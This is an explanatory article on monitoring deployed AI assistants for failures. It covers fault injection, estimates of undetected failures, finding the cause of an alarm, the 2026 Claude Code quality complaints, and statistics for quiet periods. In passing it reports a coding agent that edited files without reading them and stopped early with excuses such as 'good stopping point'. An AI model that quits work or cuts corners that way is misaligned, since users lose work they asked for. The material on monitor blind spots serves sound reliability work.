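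The smallest model recognised 24 of the 25 runs with tool errors but only one of the 25 fault-free runs, so its high score on tool errors would be of little use in practice. The study tested only general-purpose language models with no special training or examples, and a simple rule might do better on faults such as repeated calls.

AgentTelemetry, a monitoring toolkit, did much better in its developers' own tests, detecting all eight kinds of fault. But it has modules designed to detect several of these, including endless retries and excessively long inputs. The result is good evidence that the modules work as intended, but only weak evidence that the toolkit would detect faults its developers did not anticipate.

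Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors that learn only from healthy runs. Across nine sets of real agent runs, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of introduced loops, but only 5% to 50% of malformed data and 0% to 20% of wrong documents. On another group's collection of runs, the monitor caught 51% of failures when at least nine steps remained after the fault began, and none when three or fewer remained.

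Dubey also planned to send doubtful cases to a judge, and at first assumed the judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. When tested, the judge caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. In a simulation with these measured rates, the combined system achieved 43% of the detection achieved by judging every step, instead of the expected 82%.

### Whether introduced faults resemble natural ones

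The main objection to fault injection is that introduced faults may be different from natural ones or easier to catch. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting false statements by language models, warns that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. One reason, noted in *OptArgus* (2026), is that natural outputs often contain several overlapping errors, while testers tend to introduce one at a time.

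Dubey's monitors did poorly on natural failures. Of 30 runs without introduced faults, 11 failed. The monitors caught one of the three runs with invented figures and were no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones. This result may exaggerate the difference in performance between introduced and natural faults, because there were only 11 failures and these runs used a more random setting than the monitors' training runs. Seven of the failed runs stopped early, and a five-line check for a missing final answer caught all seven.

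An introduced fault can also be easy to find because the tester left a trace. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, edited records of agents' work so that a step appeared to use an outdated version of a file. The edit broke a pattern that all the untouched records followed, and a trivial rule that looked for the break found every fault. Their standard for introduced faults has five requirements:

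1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No simple rule can find it from traces of the editing.
3. Faulty and clean runs are otherwise similar.
4. The labels don't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the fault is real.

Zhao and colleagues then tried a second editing method that avoided the trace, but they could not show that it met the first three requirements, and nobody had yet done the human check. They did not count results from either method as evidence, which is stricter than the standard used in most benchmarks.

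Testers can make introduced faults more realistic by varying their kind, size, duration and combination, and by copying the mix of faults in real incidents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its mix of faults for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects, though such threads leave out failures that nobody noticed.

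Testers can also create conditions in which the system makes its own mistakes. *Mycelium* calls the results semi-natural and gives the example of a dataset whose makers withheld the documents a model needed to answer. The shop could hide the refund policy from a copy of its assistant and have reviewers label the answers. These errors would probably be closer to real ones than sentences a tester made up.

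Keeping some faults secret from a monitor's designers helps test whether it recognises faults they didn't expect. One team can build the monitor while another chooses the faults. Dubey wrote a set of checks after studying failed runs, and they caught 96% of those failures. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. This is good evidence that the checks work on new cases of similar tasks, but a kind of fault kept secret from Dubey would be a harder test.

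Introduced faults may be inadequate substitutes for natural ones even when the two match closely in their statistics. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared introduced arithmetic errors with models' own and found that the introduced errors covered nearly all the natural kinds, but training on them failed to teach the models to correct themselves. That experiment concerned training, so it doesn't directly show that a monitor would fail too.

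The objection matters less if the shop's monitor fails the test than if it passes, because a monitor that misses crude, introduced errors will probably miss subtle natural ones as well.

### Estimating missed natural failures

Capture-recapture compares two incomplete lists of natural failures to estimate the total number, including those nobody found. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. Researchers have since applied it to software faults.

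Suppose the monitor finds 60 real failures in a month, users report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitor found 20 of the 40 that users reported, or half. If it also found half of all failures, the total is:

total = monitor's failures × users' failures / failures on both lists = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two lists contain 80 different failures, so an estimated 40 more appear on neither. The monitor missed an estimated 60, including those 40. Because only 20 failures appear on both lists, the 95% interval for the total is wide, about 100 to 160.

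The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, so that a failure found by one is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Monitors and users both tend to notice obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If another 80 failures are too subtle for either source to find, the lists and the estimate of 120 stay the same, but the true total is 200.

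Dubey's results show how large this bias can be, because the true number of introduced faults was known. Two detectors examined 1,002 faulty runs. One caught 645 and the other caught 429, including 372 that both caught. Capture-recapture estimates the total at 645 × 429 / 372, or about 744. This implies that 42 faults escaped both detectors, when the actual number was 300.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. If staff correct flagged conversations before customers notice the error, fewer failures appear on both lists. In the first example, preventing 10 of the 20 shared reports would leave 30 user reports and an overlap of 10, raising the estimate from 120 to 180. Poor record matching can also raise the estimate. If the shop fails to link 5 complaints to the conversations the monitor flagged, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 160.

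The shop can avoid most of this dependence by replacing user reports with failures that reviewers find in a random sample of conversations. Random selection doesn't favour obvious failures, but reviewers may still miss the same subtle errors that the monitor misses.

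## Finding the cause of an alarm

In an example from the first section, the shop restored its old model after a jump in wrong answers, but the real cause was a courier's new date format. A more orderly search would have found the courier first:

| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm on new data | Chance |
| Check the instrument | A change in how the shop measures errors |
| Split by version, platform and user group | Causes that would affect all groups equally |
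| Line up the onset with releases | Changes made after the errors began |
| Reproduce the fault | Explanations that need particular customers or live traffic |
| Remove one change at a time | Changes that have no effect on the fault |
| Reverse the change and watch a control | A recovery that would have happened anyway |

### From the alarm to the courier

Suppose reviewers find 41 wrong answers in 1,000 conversations from June 12. The shop labels another 1,000 from the same day and finds 39. A healthy assistant would give that many wrong answers in about one of every 10,000 samples, so chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. Because of regression to the mean, the shop estimates the error rate from the second sample alone.

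The reviewers may have become stricter, so the shop tests them with anchors, just as it tested the judge. It mixes 50 wrong and 150 acceptable conversations from May into the next batch, and the reviewers give nearly all of them the same labels as before.

Skipping this check can spread a false alarm to a large audience. In April 2026, the company BridgeMind AI reran its benchmark and announced that invented statements by the model Claude Opus 4.6 had risen by 98%. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports that critics found the two runs used tests of different sizes, and that results on the shared tasks had hardly changed. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* attributes a similar objection to the researcher Paul Calcraft.

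Next, the shop splits its 2,000 labelled answers into groups. Website and app customers have the same error rate, so a fault in only the website or only the app is unlikely. But of the 200 answers to delivery questions about orders with one courier, 42 are wrong, when the usual 1% error rate would give two. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, even when many small groups are compared. All other groups have their normal error rates.

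Reviewers then label some of this courier's conversations from each of the previous ten days and find that the errors began on June 10. This rules out a new returns page that went live on June 11. The two remaining changes, the new model and the courier's new date format, were both made the night before the errors started, so timing can't distinguish between them. Timing is even less informative when releases are frequent, because almost any fault will appear soon after one. Anthropic's *Changelog* for its programming assistant, Claude Code, lists one version on April 17, 2026 and another on April 18.

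A tester reproduces the fault by giving a copy of the assistant 200 invented orders in the new date format, and 43 of the answers are wrong. The shop now has a test that takes minutes and doesn't depend on which customers write in. If the test had found no errors, the fault could still have been real, because the copy might have lacked whatever triggers it.

Removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matter is called ablation. With two suspects, the tester can try all four combinations:

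| | Old date format | New date format |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 wrong of 200 | 41 wrong of 200 |
| New model | 3 wrong of 200 | 43 wrong of 200 |

The new format causes the errors with either model. Testing every combination helps because changes can interact. If the errors occurred only when the new model and the new format were used together, undoing either change would stop them, and the shop might blame whichever it undid first. If each change caused the errors by itself, undoing only one would not stop them, and the shop might wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

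Finally, the shop reverses the change in live service by converting the courier's dates to the old format before the assistant reads them, for a random half of customers. The next day, reviewers find wrong answers to 1 in 100 questions about the courier's deliveries with the conversion and 20 in 100 without it. If the courier had fixed its own data that morning, errors would have fallen in both halves. When a shop has to reverse a change for everyone at once, it can use difference-in-differences, with questions about other couriers as the control.

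Rolling back a whole release is a cruder experiment because it undoes many changes at once. A rollback can also remove the cause without fixing the problem. If the assistant had saved wrong delivery dates in customers' records, it would keep repeating them after the shop fixed the format.

### The complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, many developers were convinced that Claude Code had become careless. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, filed the best-documented complaint in early April as issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. According to TechRadar, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

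*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the analysis behind her complaint. Ben Vanik, a developer, had Claude analyse the logs of his work on four projects from January 30 to April 1. The logs contained 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to read or edit a file or run a program.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to 23 |
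|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The share of Vanik's messages that showed frustration also rose, from 5.8% before March 8 to 9.8% afterwards.

Between March 5 and 12, Anthropic gradually stopped showing users the reasoning that Claude writes before it acts. The analysis claims that the decline "correlates precisely" with this change. It attributes the decline to Claude reasoning less and therefore editing code without studying it first.

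Vanik estimated the length of reasoning he couldn't see from the length of a signature that stays in the log when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks that had both the signature and the text, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

### Cherny's objection

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the issue and on Hacker News that the March change only hid the reasoning from the interface and did not affect how much the model reasoned. The stored transcripts no longer contained the reasoning text, so Claude might have concluded from them that the reasoning had not taken place.

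Cherny also named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning. From February 9, when Opus 4.6 became available in Claude Code, the model set the length of its own reasoning. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons, to medium.

The analysis's own estimates support Cherny's objection about the hidden text. The typical reasoning block had about 560 characters in the first five days of March, when nearly all reasoning was still visible, and about 600 after Anthropic hid all of it. But his objection doesn't explain the fall in February, and it doesn't apply to the counts of files read and edited, which don't depend on seeing the reasoning.

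In the same discussion, the analyst replied that he already used maximum effort and had switched off the adaptive setting. He believed that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its computers were busy. His data gives little support for this, because after March 8 the estimated reasoning was longer during the working day on the US west coast (589 characters) than in the evening and at night (485). He interpreted the large differences between individual hours as a sign of rationing, but the highest hourly figure came from only 13 blocks.

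### Anthropic's post-mortem

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem published on April 23, attributes the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Those on the default setting |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those left idle for over an hour |
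| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | Those with the new instructions, including on the new Opus 4.7 |

The bug came from a change meant to make old sessions faster to resume. Engineers intended to delete a session's earlier reasoning once, when the user came back after an idle hour, but the software deleted it on every turn from then on. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

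The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems or distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One concerned message queues and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

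The April instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from Claude Code's standing instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

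Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error for the 3% drop. If success fell from 80% to 77% of tasks, detecting the change with 80% power would take about 2,900 tasks in each of two independent samples, or fewer if the same tasks were run both ways. The drop appeared in only one of several tests, so chance may have exaggerated it.

Outsiders were unlikely to detect such a drop. One independent tracker ran 50 programming tasks a day, and its maker wrote on Hacker News that the daily confidence intervals were too wide to be very useful. Pooling the four days that the instruction was live would have given 200 results and, at an 80% success rate, a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

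After the incident, Anthropic also asked its models to review the code that had introduced the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when engineers supplied all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew which repositories were relevant, but reviewers of new code often don't.

### Which complaints the evidence supports

The deletion bug explains why Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive in late March, as users reported. The complaint that it seemed less intelligent from early March fits the lower effort setting, which Anthropic's tests had found slightly less capable. Some users also noticed that they reached their usage limits faster. Anthropic believes the deletion bug caused this too, because deleting reasoning prevented the service from reusing stored text.

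The bug probably affected more work than Anthropic's term "corner case" suggests. Willison (2026) estimates in *24th April 2026* that he does more prompting in sessions he has left idle than in new ones.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judges that the symptoms in Laurenzo's complaint align closely with the three causes. The dates give a different picture:

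| Week starting | Files read per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model decides how long to think |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort, and reasoning starts to disappear from view |
| March 9 | 2.2 | All reasoning hidden |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Deletion bug |
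| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The logs end on April 1, so the April instruction can't have affected them, and the deletion bug was present only for the last week of the logs. If Vanik used maximum effort throughout, the lower default didn't affect him either. The February change in how long the model thinks fits the timing better, but he reported switching that off.

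The growth in his workload is a serious confounder. In February he ran one to three sessions at once, and in early March he expanded to five to ten or more, across ten projects. His requests to the model rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March. On new projects with less supervision, the model could read fewer files per edit even if it had not changed. The ratio also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 within the period that the analysis treats as healthy, which suggests it varies a lot with the type of work. That period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with 15,000 in the March period.

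A count of Claude's excuses for stopping is weaker evidence. Vanik wrote a script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" and forces Claude to continue. It caught 173 cases in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. But he wrote the script in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after an incident, so it may have caught none earlier only because it wasn't running.

The logs are good evidence that Claude worked differently for this developer in March, but they don't show whether the cause was a change in the model or in his projects. A much better test would be to send the same tasks through Claude Code and through Anthropic's API with the same settings. One participant in the Hacker News discussion asked the author whether he had such a comparison.

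### Users who doubted the explanation

Many users did not accept the post-mortem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes one who appreciated it but did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything. Others suspected that the company was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but it has repeatedly denied degrading its models on purpose.

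InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to cut costs and used speed as an excuse. The motive is hard to establish from outside, but it doesn't affect the diagnosis, because the bug would have made Claude forgetful either way.

A stronger objection is that the list of causes may be incomplete. In the discussion of Cherny's reply, one user reported the same decline with a different coding tool that had hardly changed since December, and another reported it with an old version of Claude Code. If they were right, something besides the three changes was involved. Anthropic states that its API was unaffected, but outsiders cannot verify this. Willison recorded an earlier case, in August 2025, in which a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software degraded a model.

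Individual impressions are unreliable when results vary widely. In the Hacker News thread *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a user describes giving Claude nearly the same request several times with the same settings and getting plans that ranged from "beautiful" to unusable. Another participant, in an earlier discussion, thought people come to expect more from a model over time.

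Some of the doubters' measurements are also hard to assess. Nolan reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, but she doesn't give the number of tasks or the dates. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found that the instruction to write less was still in place after Anthropic had announced its removal. He wrote a script to counteract it, and InfoQ treats the improvement that followed as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five problems at once and he ran no control, so the improvement is weak evidence about any one of them.

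Between April 10 and 16, none of the three changes was active in the current version. If Anthropic's list is complete, Claude Code should have recovered that week. The number of complaints can't show whether it did. Laurenzo's post went viral on X on April 11, according to VentureBeat, and could have prompted more complaints. Some users would also have been running older versions. Anthropic could have compared Claude Code with direct use of its API before and after each reversal, but the post-mortem contains no such comparison.

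### Acting before the cause is known

Even a well-run search takes days, and customers may get wrong answers the whole time. The shop should therefore act before it knows the cause if:

probability of failure × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

Suppose the assistant is failing on one day in 20, with 4% of conversations wrong, and is healthy on the others. The shop's rule of 29 wrong answers in 1,000 raises an alarm on 97% of the failing days and 3% of the healthy ones. When the alarm goes off, the probability of a failure is:

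(0.05 × 0.97) / (0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 63%

A failure produces 200 extra wrong answers a day. If each costs the shop $10 and the search for the cause takes three days, waiting costs $6,000. Returning to the old model for those three days costs $1,500 in engineers' time and lost improvements. If only the new model could have caused a failure, and the probability of a failure is 0.63, going back saves an expected 0.63 × $6,000, or about $3,800. This is more than the $1,500 cost, so the shop should return to the old model. It should do the same whenever the probability of a failure is above $1,500 / $6,000, or 25%.

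The loss avoided depends on whether the action would work. If only half of such failures come from the model, going back avoids an average of $3,000 per failure, and the expected saving falls to about $1,900. That is still more than $1,500, so going back was a reasonable decision in the courier example, even though it didn't fix the problem. Replacing the assistant with staff would work whatever the cause, but it would cost $60,000 at $2 a conversation.

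A more harmful fault justifies going back to the old model at a much lower probability. If the assistant might be paying $50,000 a day in duplicate refunds, waiting three days would cost $150,000. The shop should then go back at a probability of just 1%, if that would stop the payments.

The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to withdraw the April instruction based on one test, since deleting a sentence has little downside. Restoring high effort, which took Anthropic 34 days, had a real downside because users would wait longer and reach their limits sooner.

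Quick checks are usually worth making first. Each hour of delay costs the shop about $50 in expected harm, and splitting the existing labels by courier might take an hour and save the $1,500.

The shop should also save its logs before it acts and, if the possible harm is small enough, keep a comparison group. A random tenth of customers left on the new model would have about 1,000 conversations a day. If the model caused the failure, about 20 more of these customers would get a wrong answer each day, at a cost of $200. In a little over a day, the shop would have the 1,100 labels per group it needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between wrong-answer rates of 2% and 4%.

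## What it means when monitoring finds nothing

On most days no alarm goes off, and the shop has to decide how much it can conclude from that. Suppose it worries that the assistant might show one customer's address to another, which a healthy assistant never does. The shop adds an automated check for such leaks, and after a month the check has found none. There are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | What to do |
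|---|---|---|
| There was no failure | The assistant kept every address private | Rule out the other explanations |
| There was too little data | The check covered only 300 of the month's 300,000 conversations | Calculate the highest failure rate that fits the data |
| The monitor can't detect this failure | The check recognises only English addresses, and the leaks were in Spanish | Introduce known leaks, as in the section on fault injection |
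| The monitor has stopped working | The check's password expired, so it can't read new conversations | Send regular test alerts |

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers read a random 300 conversations and find no leak. If a share *p* of all conversations contains a leak, the probability that *n* random conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

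(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the shop finds no leaks in 300 conversations, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1%. At 10,000 conversations a day, the assistant could be leaking 100 addresses a day, and the shop would still have a 5% chance of finding none in its sample. If reviewers read all of one day's conversations and found no leaks, the bound on the assistant's usual leak rate would be 0.03%, or three leaks a day.

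*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied this rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. Some surgeons had already called the technique the method of choice, which Eypasch considered premature, or even irresponsible, if they based it on a single study.

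The bound is higher if nobody reads the conversations and an automated check screens them instead. If the check catches 60% of leaks, the probability that it finds one in a given conversation is 0.6 × *p*, and the bound becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × sensitivity) = 3 / (300 × 0.6) = 1.7%

The sensitivity is also an estimate. If it comes from a test in which the check caught 12 of 20 introduced leaks, the true sensitivity could be as low as 36%, which would raise the bound to 2.8%. If the check can't detect Spanish addresses at all, checking more conversations won't give a bound on leaks in Spanish.

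The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and typical of the period in question. If all 300 come from one afternoon, the bound applies only to that afternoon.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be cautious can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose each leak would cost the shop $500. At the bound of 1%, leaks would cost $50,000 a day, so the shop might replace the assistant with staff for $20,000 a day. But if similar assistants leak an address about once in 100,000 conversations, 300 clean conversations barely change that estimate, and the expected cost is about $50 a day. The paper recommends including this outside information in a prior, a distribution of plausible rates set before seeing the data.

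An estimate made without outside information still depends on the choice of prior. After 300 conversations without a leak, two priors that statisticians commonly use when they know nothing in advance give average leak rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. Outside information can also mislead if the shop's assistant has access to more addresses than the assistants it is compared with.

### Checking that the monitor still works

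A monitor that has stopped working usually produces the same empty chart as one watching a healthy system. Operators can tell the two apart by sending test alerts. For example, if a monitor checks conversations for leaked addresses, a program can add an invented conversation containing one to the monitor's input every hour. The alert should then reach the phone of the engineer on duty, marked as a test at the last step. Because a broken monitor can't report its own failure, a separate program on different equipment should raise an alarm if no test alert has arrived for two hours.

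The test should follow the whole route that a real alert would take. If the test starts after the check has read the conversation, it can't reveal that the check has lost access to the records. Even a test of the whole route shows only that the monitor can detect one obvious leak. To measure how many subtle leaks the monitor misses, the shop needs the larger set of introduced faults from the earlier section.

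The usual number of flags can also help show whether the judge is working. The shop's judge flags about 650 conversations on a healthy day, and that number would rarely fall below 575 by chance, so a day with no flags is a sign that the judge is broken. The shop should also compare the number of conversations the judge read with the number the assistant handled, separately for each server. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. If one server stops sending its logs, the overall error count can fall because that server's errors are missing.

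Polio surveillance has a similar built-in test. Doctors report every child with sudden limp paralysis, and laboratories test the child's stool for poliovirus. Other illnesses cause the same paralysis, so reports should keep arriving even where there is no polio. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) gives the target for polio-endemic countries as at least two reports of non-polio paralysis a year per 100,000 children under 15. Laboratories should also find enteroviruses, the family that includes poliovirus, in at least half of sewage samples.

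A monitor can pass one such test and still work badly. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) examined Australia's surveillance from 2000 to 2005. Doctors reported paralysis at about the expected rate, but they collected adequate stool samples in only 29% of cases, against a target of 80%. If one person in 100,000 had been infected, the system would have had an 8.2% chance of detecting polio in a given month. If it had met both targets, the chance would have been 23.8%.

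### Showing that two periods are equivalent

The rate of wrong answers never falls to zero, so for this signal, finding nothing means finding no significant change. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can occur when there is no meaningful difference or when the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of research papers wrongly report a non-significant result as showing no effect.

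A weak test can miss a real change even when it is repeated. Suppose the rate of wrong answers has doubred from 2% to 4%, and the shop labels 100 conversations from each period. It has almost a 90% chance of finding no significant difference. If it repeats the comparison with new samples, it has a better than 75% chance of finding nothing both times. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticizes projects that repeat published experiments and count two non-significant results as a success, because small enough samples almost guarantee that outcome.

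An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a difference large enough to matter, and asks whether the data contradict it. The common version uses two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin within which a change is too small to matter. The shop chooses one percentage point in either direction.
2. Test the assumption that the rate has risen by one point or more.
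3. Test the assumption that the rate has fallen by one point or more.
4. If both tests reject their assumption at the 5% level, conclude that any change is smaller than the margin.

An equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change and check that it lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error.

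Here is how the shop would compare May with July at three sample sizes:

| Labels per month | Wrong in May and July | p-value of the ordinary test | 90% interval for the change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 and 13 | 0.53 | −1.0 to 2.2 points | Inconclusive |
| 3,800 | 76 and 84 | 0.52 | −0.3 to 0.8 points | Equivalent |
| 50,000 | 1,000 and 1,100 | 0.03 | 0.1 to 0.3 points | Equivalent, with a small rise |

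The ordinary test gives nearly the same p-value for 500 labels as for 3,800, but only the larger sample rules out a rise of one point. The test against that rise has a p-value of 0.34 with 500 labels and 0.008 with 3,800. With 3,800 labels, the test against a fall has a p-value of 0.0001. With 50,000 labels, the shop can be fairly sure both that the assistant has got slightly worse and that the change is too small to matter by the shop's own standard.

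If the two rates are really equal, the shop needs about 3,400 labels per month for an 80% chance of showing that they are within one percentage point of each other. For a margin of half a percentage point, it needs about 13,400 per month.

The shop has to choose the margin before seeing the results because almost any result would pass with a wide enough margin. After seeing the interval for 500 labels, someone could propose a margin of 2.5 points, which would treat more than a doubling of wrong answers as harmless. Regulators avoid this by setting a standard. For generic drugs, an example Tomek and colleagues give, the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's level in the body to the original's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

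Halsey also describes the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two specific rates fit the data. The 84 wrong answers in 3,800 are about 58 times as likely if the July rate is 2% as if it is 3%. By a convention Halsey cites, a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong. For 13 wrong answers in 500, the ratio is about 0.8, so the data fit both rates about equally well. A high ratio doesn't show that the rate is exactly 2%, because a third rate, such as 2.2%, may fit better than either.

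### How far a quiet period should lower suspicion

Suppose the shop installs a new model and thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a fault. Reviewers then label 1,000 conversations a day, and the shop sends an alert at 29 or more wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after a day without an alert is:

(prior × chance of no alert with a fault) / (prior × chance of no alert with a fault + (1 − prior) × chance of no alert without one)

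A healthy assistant has a 97% chance of causing no alert. If the fault would raise the error rate to 3%, there is a 40% chance of no alert, and the result is (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.97), or 9%. A quiet day should lower the shop's suspicion more for large faults than for small ones:

| Error rate if there is a fault | Chance of no alert that day | Probability of a fault after one quiet day | After five quiet days |
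|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 0.8% | Close to 0% |
| 3% | 40% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2.5% | 77% | 17% | 7% |
| Any rate, if reviewers can't recognise the errors | 97% | 20% | 20% |

The last row could apply if reviewers check answers against the same outdated refund policy that the assistant uses. The probability would then stay at 20%, however many quiet days passed.

The shop doesn't know which row applies. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that reviewers would recognise a fault that raises the error rate to 3%, and a 10% chance that they would miss it completely. After five quiet days, the probability of a fault is then 2.7%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if the shop were certain that reviewers would recognise the fault. More quiet days can't lower the probability below about 2.4%, because reviewers who can't recognise the fault would report nothing either way. Once the probability is close to that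 limit, testing the reviewers with introduced errors is more useful than waiting.

Nightingale and colleagues applied the same reasoning to wild polio in Nigeria, where surveillance detected no cases for 23 months from August 2014. They estimated that the system had a 5% to 9% chance of detecting the virus in a given month if it was present. If they assumed a 50% probability at the start that the virus was gone, 23 months without a detection raised that probability to 85%. In July 2016, doctors found new cases in the northeastern state of Borno, and genetic analysis suggested that the virus had been spreading undetected for years.

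One outcome can't prove an 85% estimate wrong, since the model gave a 15% chance that the virus was present. An earlier study, using data up to March 2015, estimated an 84% probability that polio was gone and a more than 99% chance that surveillance would find a case by the end of that year if polio remained. Conflict had made parts of the northeast inaccessible, but most districts still reported paralysis cases at well above the target rate. A monitor can therefore pass an overall test of whether it is working even though it does not cover one area.

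After the 2016 cases, a second quiet period lasted until August 2020, and the estimated probability that the virus was gone reached 98%. Nightingale and colleagues conclude that their method fits both outcomes, but two periods in one country are a small test.

Watkins and colleagues found that confidence is also limited when new problems can keep arriving. In their model of Australia, surveillance had an 8.4% chance of detecting polio in a month, and there was a 0.28% chance that a traveller would bring it in. The probability that the country was free of polio could never rise above 96.9%, even after decades without a case.

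The shop can calculate its own ceiling from the daily chance that a new fault begins, *b*, and the daily chance that the monitor detects an existing one, *s*. Ignoring false alarms:

highest probability of no fault = (1 − *b*/*s*) / (1 − *b*)

If a new fault begins on one day in 100 and the monitor has a 60% chance of catching it each day, a long run without alerts can raise the probability that the system is fault-free to at most 99.3%. With a 5% daily chance of detection, the limit falls to 81%. A year without an alert from the weaker monitor is therefore not much more reassuring than a few months.

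### Faults that affect few requests

A monitor of the overall error rate can miss a serious fault because most requests never encounter it. Suppose the company that supplies the shop's model runs it on 125 equally busy servers, and a fault on one of them doubles the error rate there from 2% to 4%. The faulty server handles 0.8% of requests, so the overall rate becomes:

0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 4% = 2.016%

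The sample-size formula for comparing two periods shows how many labels the supplier would need to detect this rise with 80% power:

| Share of requests affected | Overall error rate | Labels needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 16% | 2.32% | 32,000 |
| 5% | 2.1% | 315,000 |
| 0.8% | 2.016% | 12 million |

At 10,000 conversations a day, the shop would take more than three years to collect 12 million.

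If the supplier already suspects one server, 1,100 labels from that server in each period are enough. If it has to search all 125 servers, a Bonferroni correction raises this to about 2,800 labels per server, or 350,000 in each period. That is only 3% of 12 million, and the result also shows where the fault is.

Splitting traffic into groups helps only if it separates affected requests from the rest. If the supplier splits its traffic by country and every country uses all the servers, the fault still affects 0.8% of requests in each group. The shop can split its conversations by server only if the supplier includes the server's name with each reply.

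### The faults in Claude in 2025

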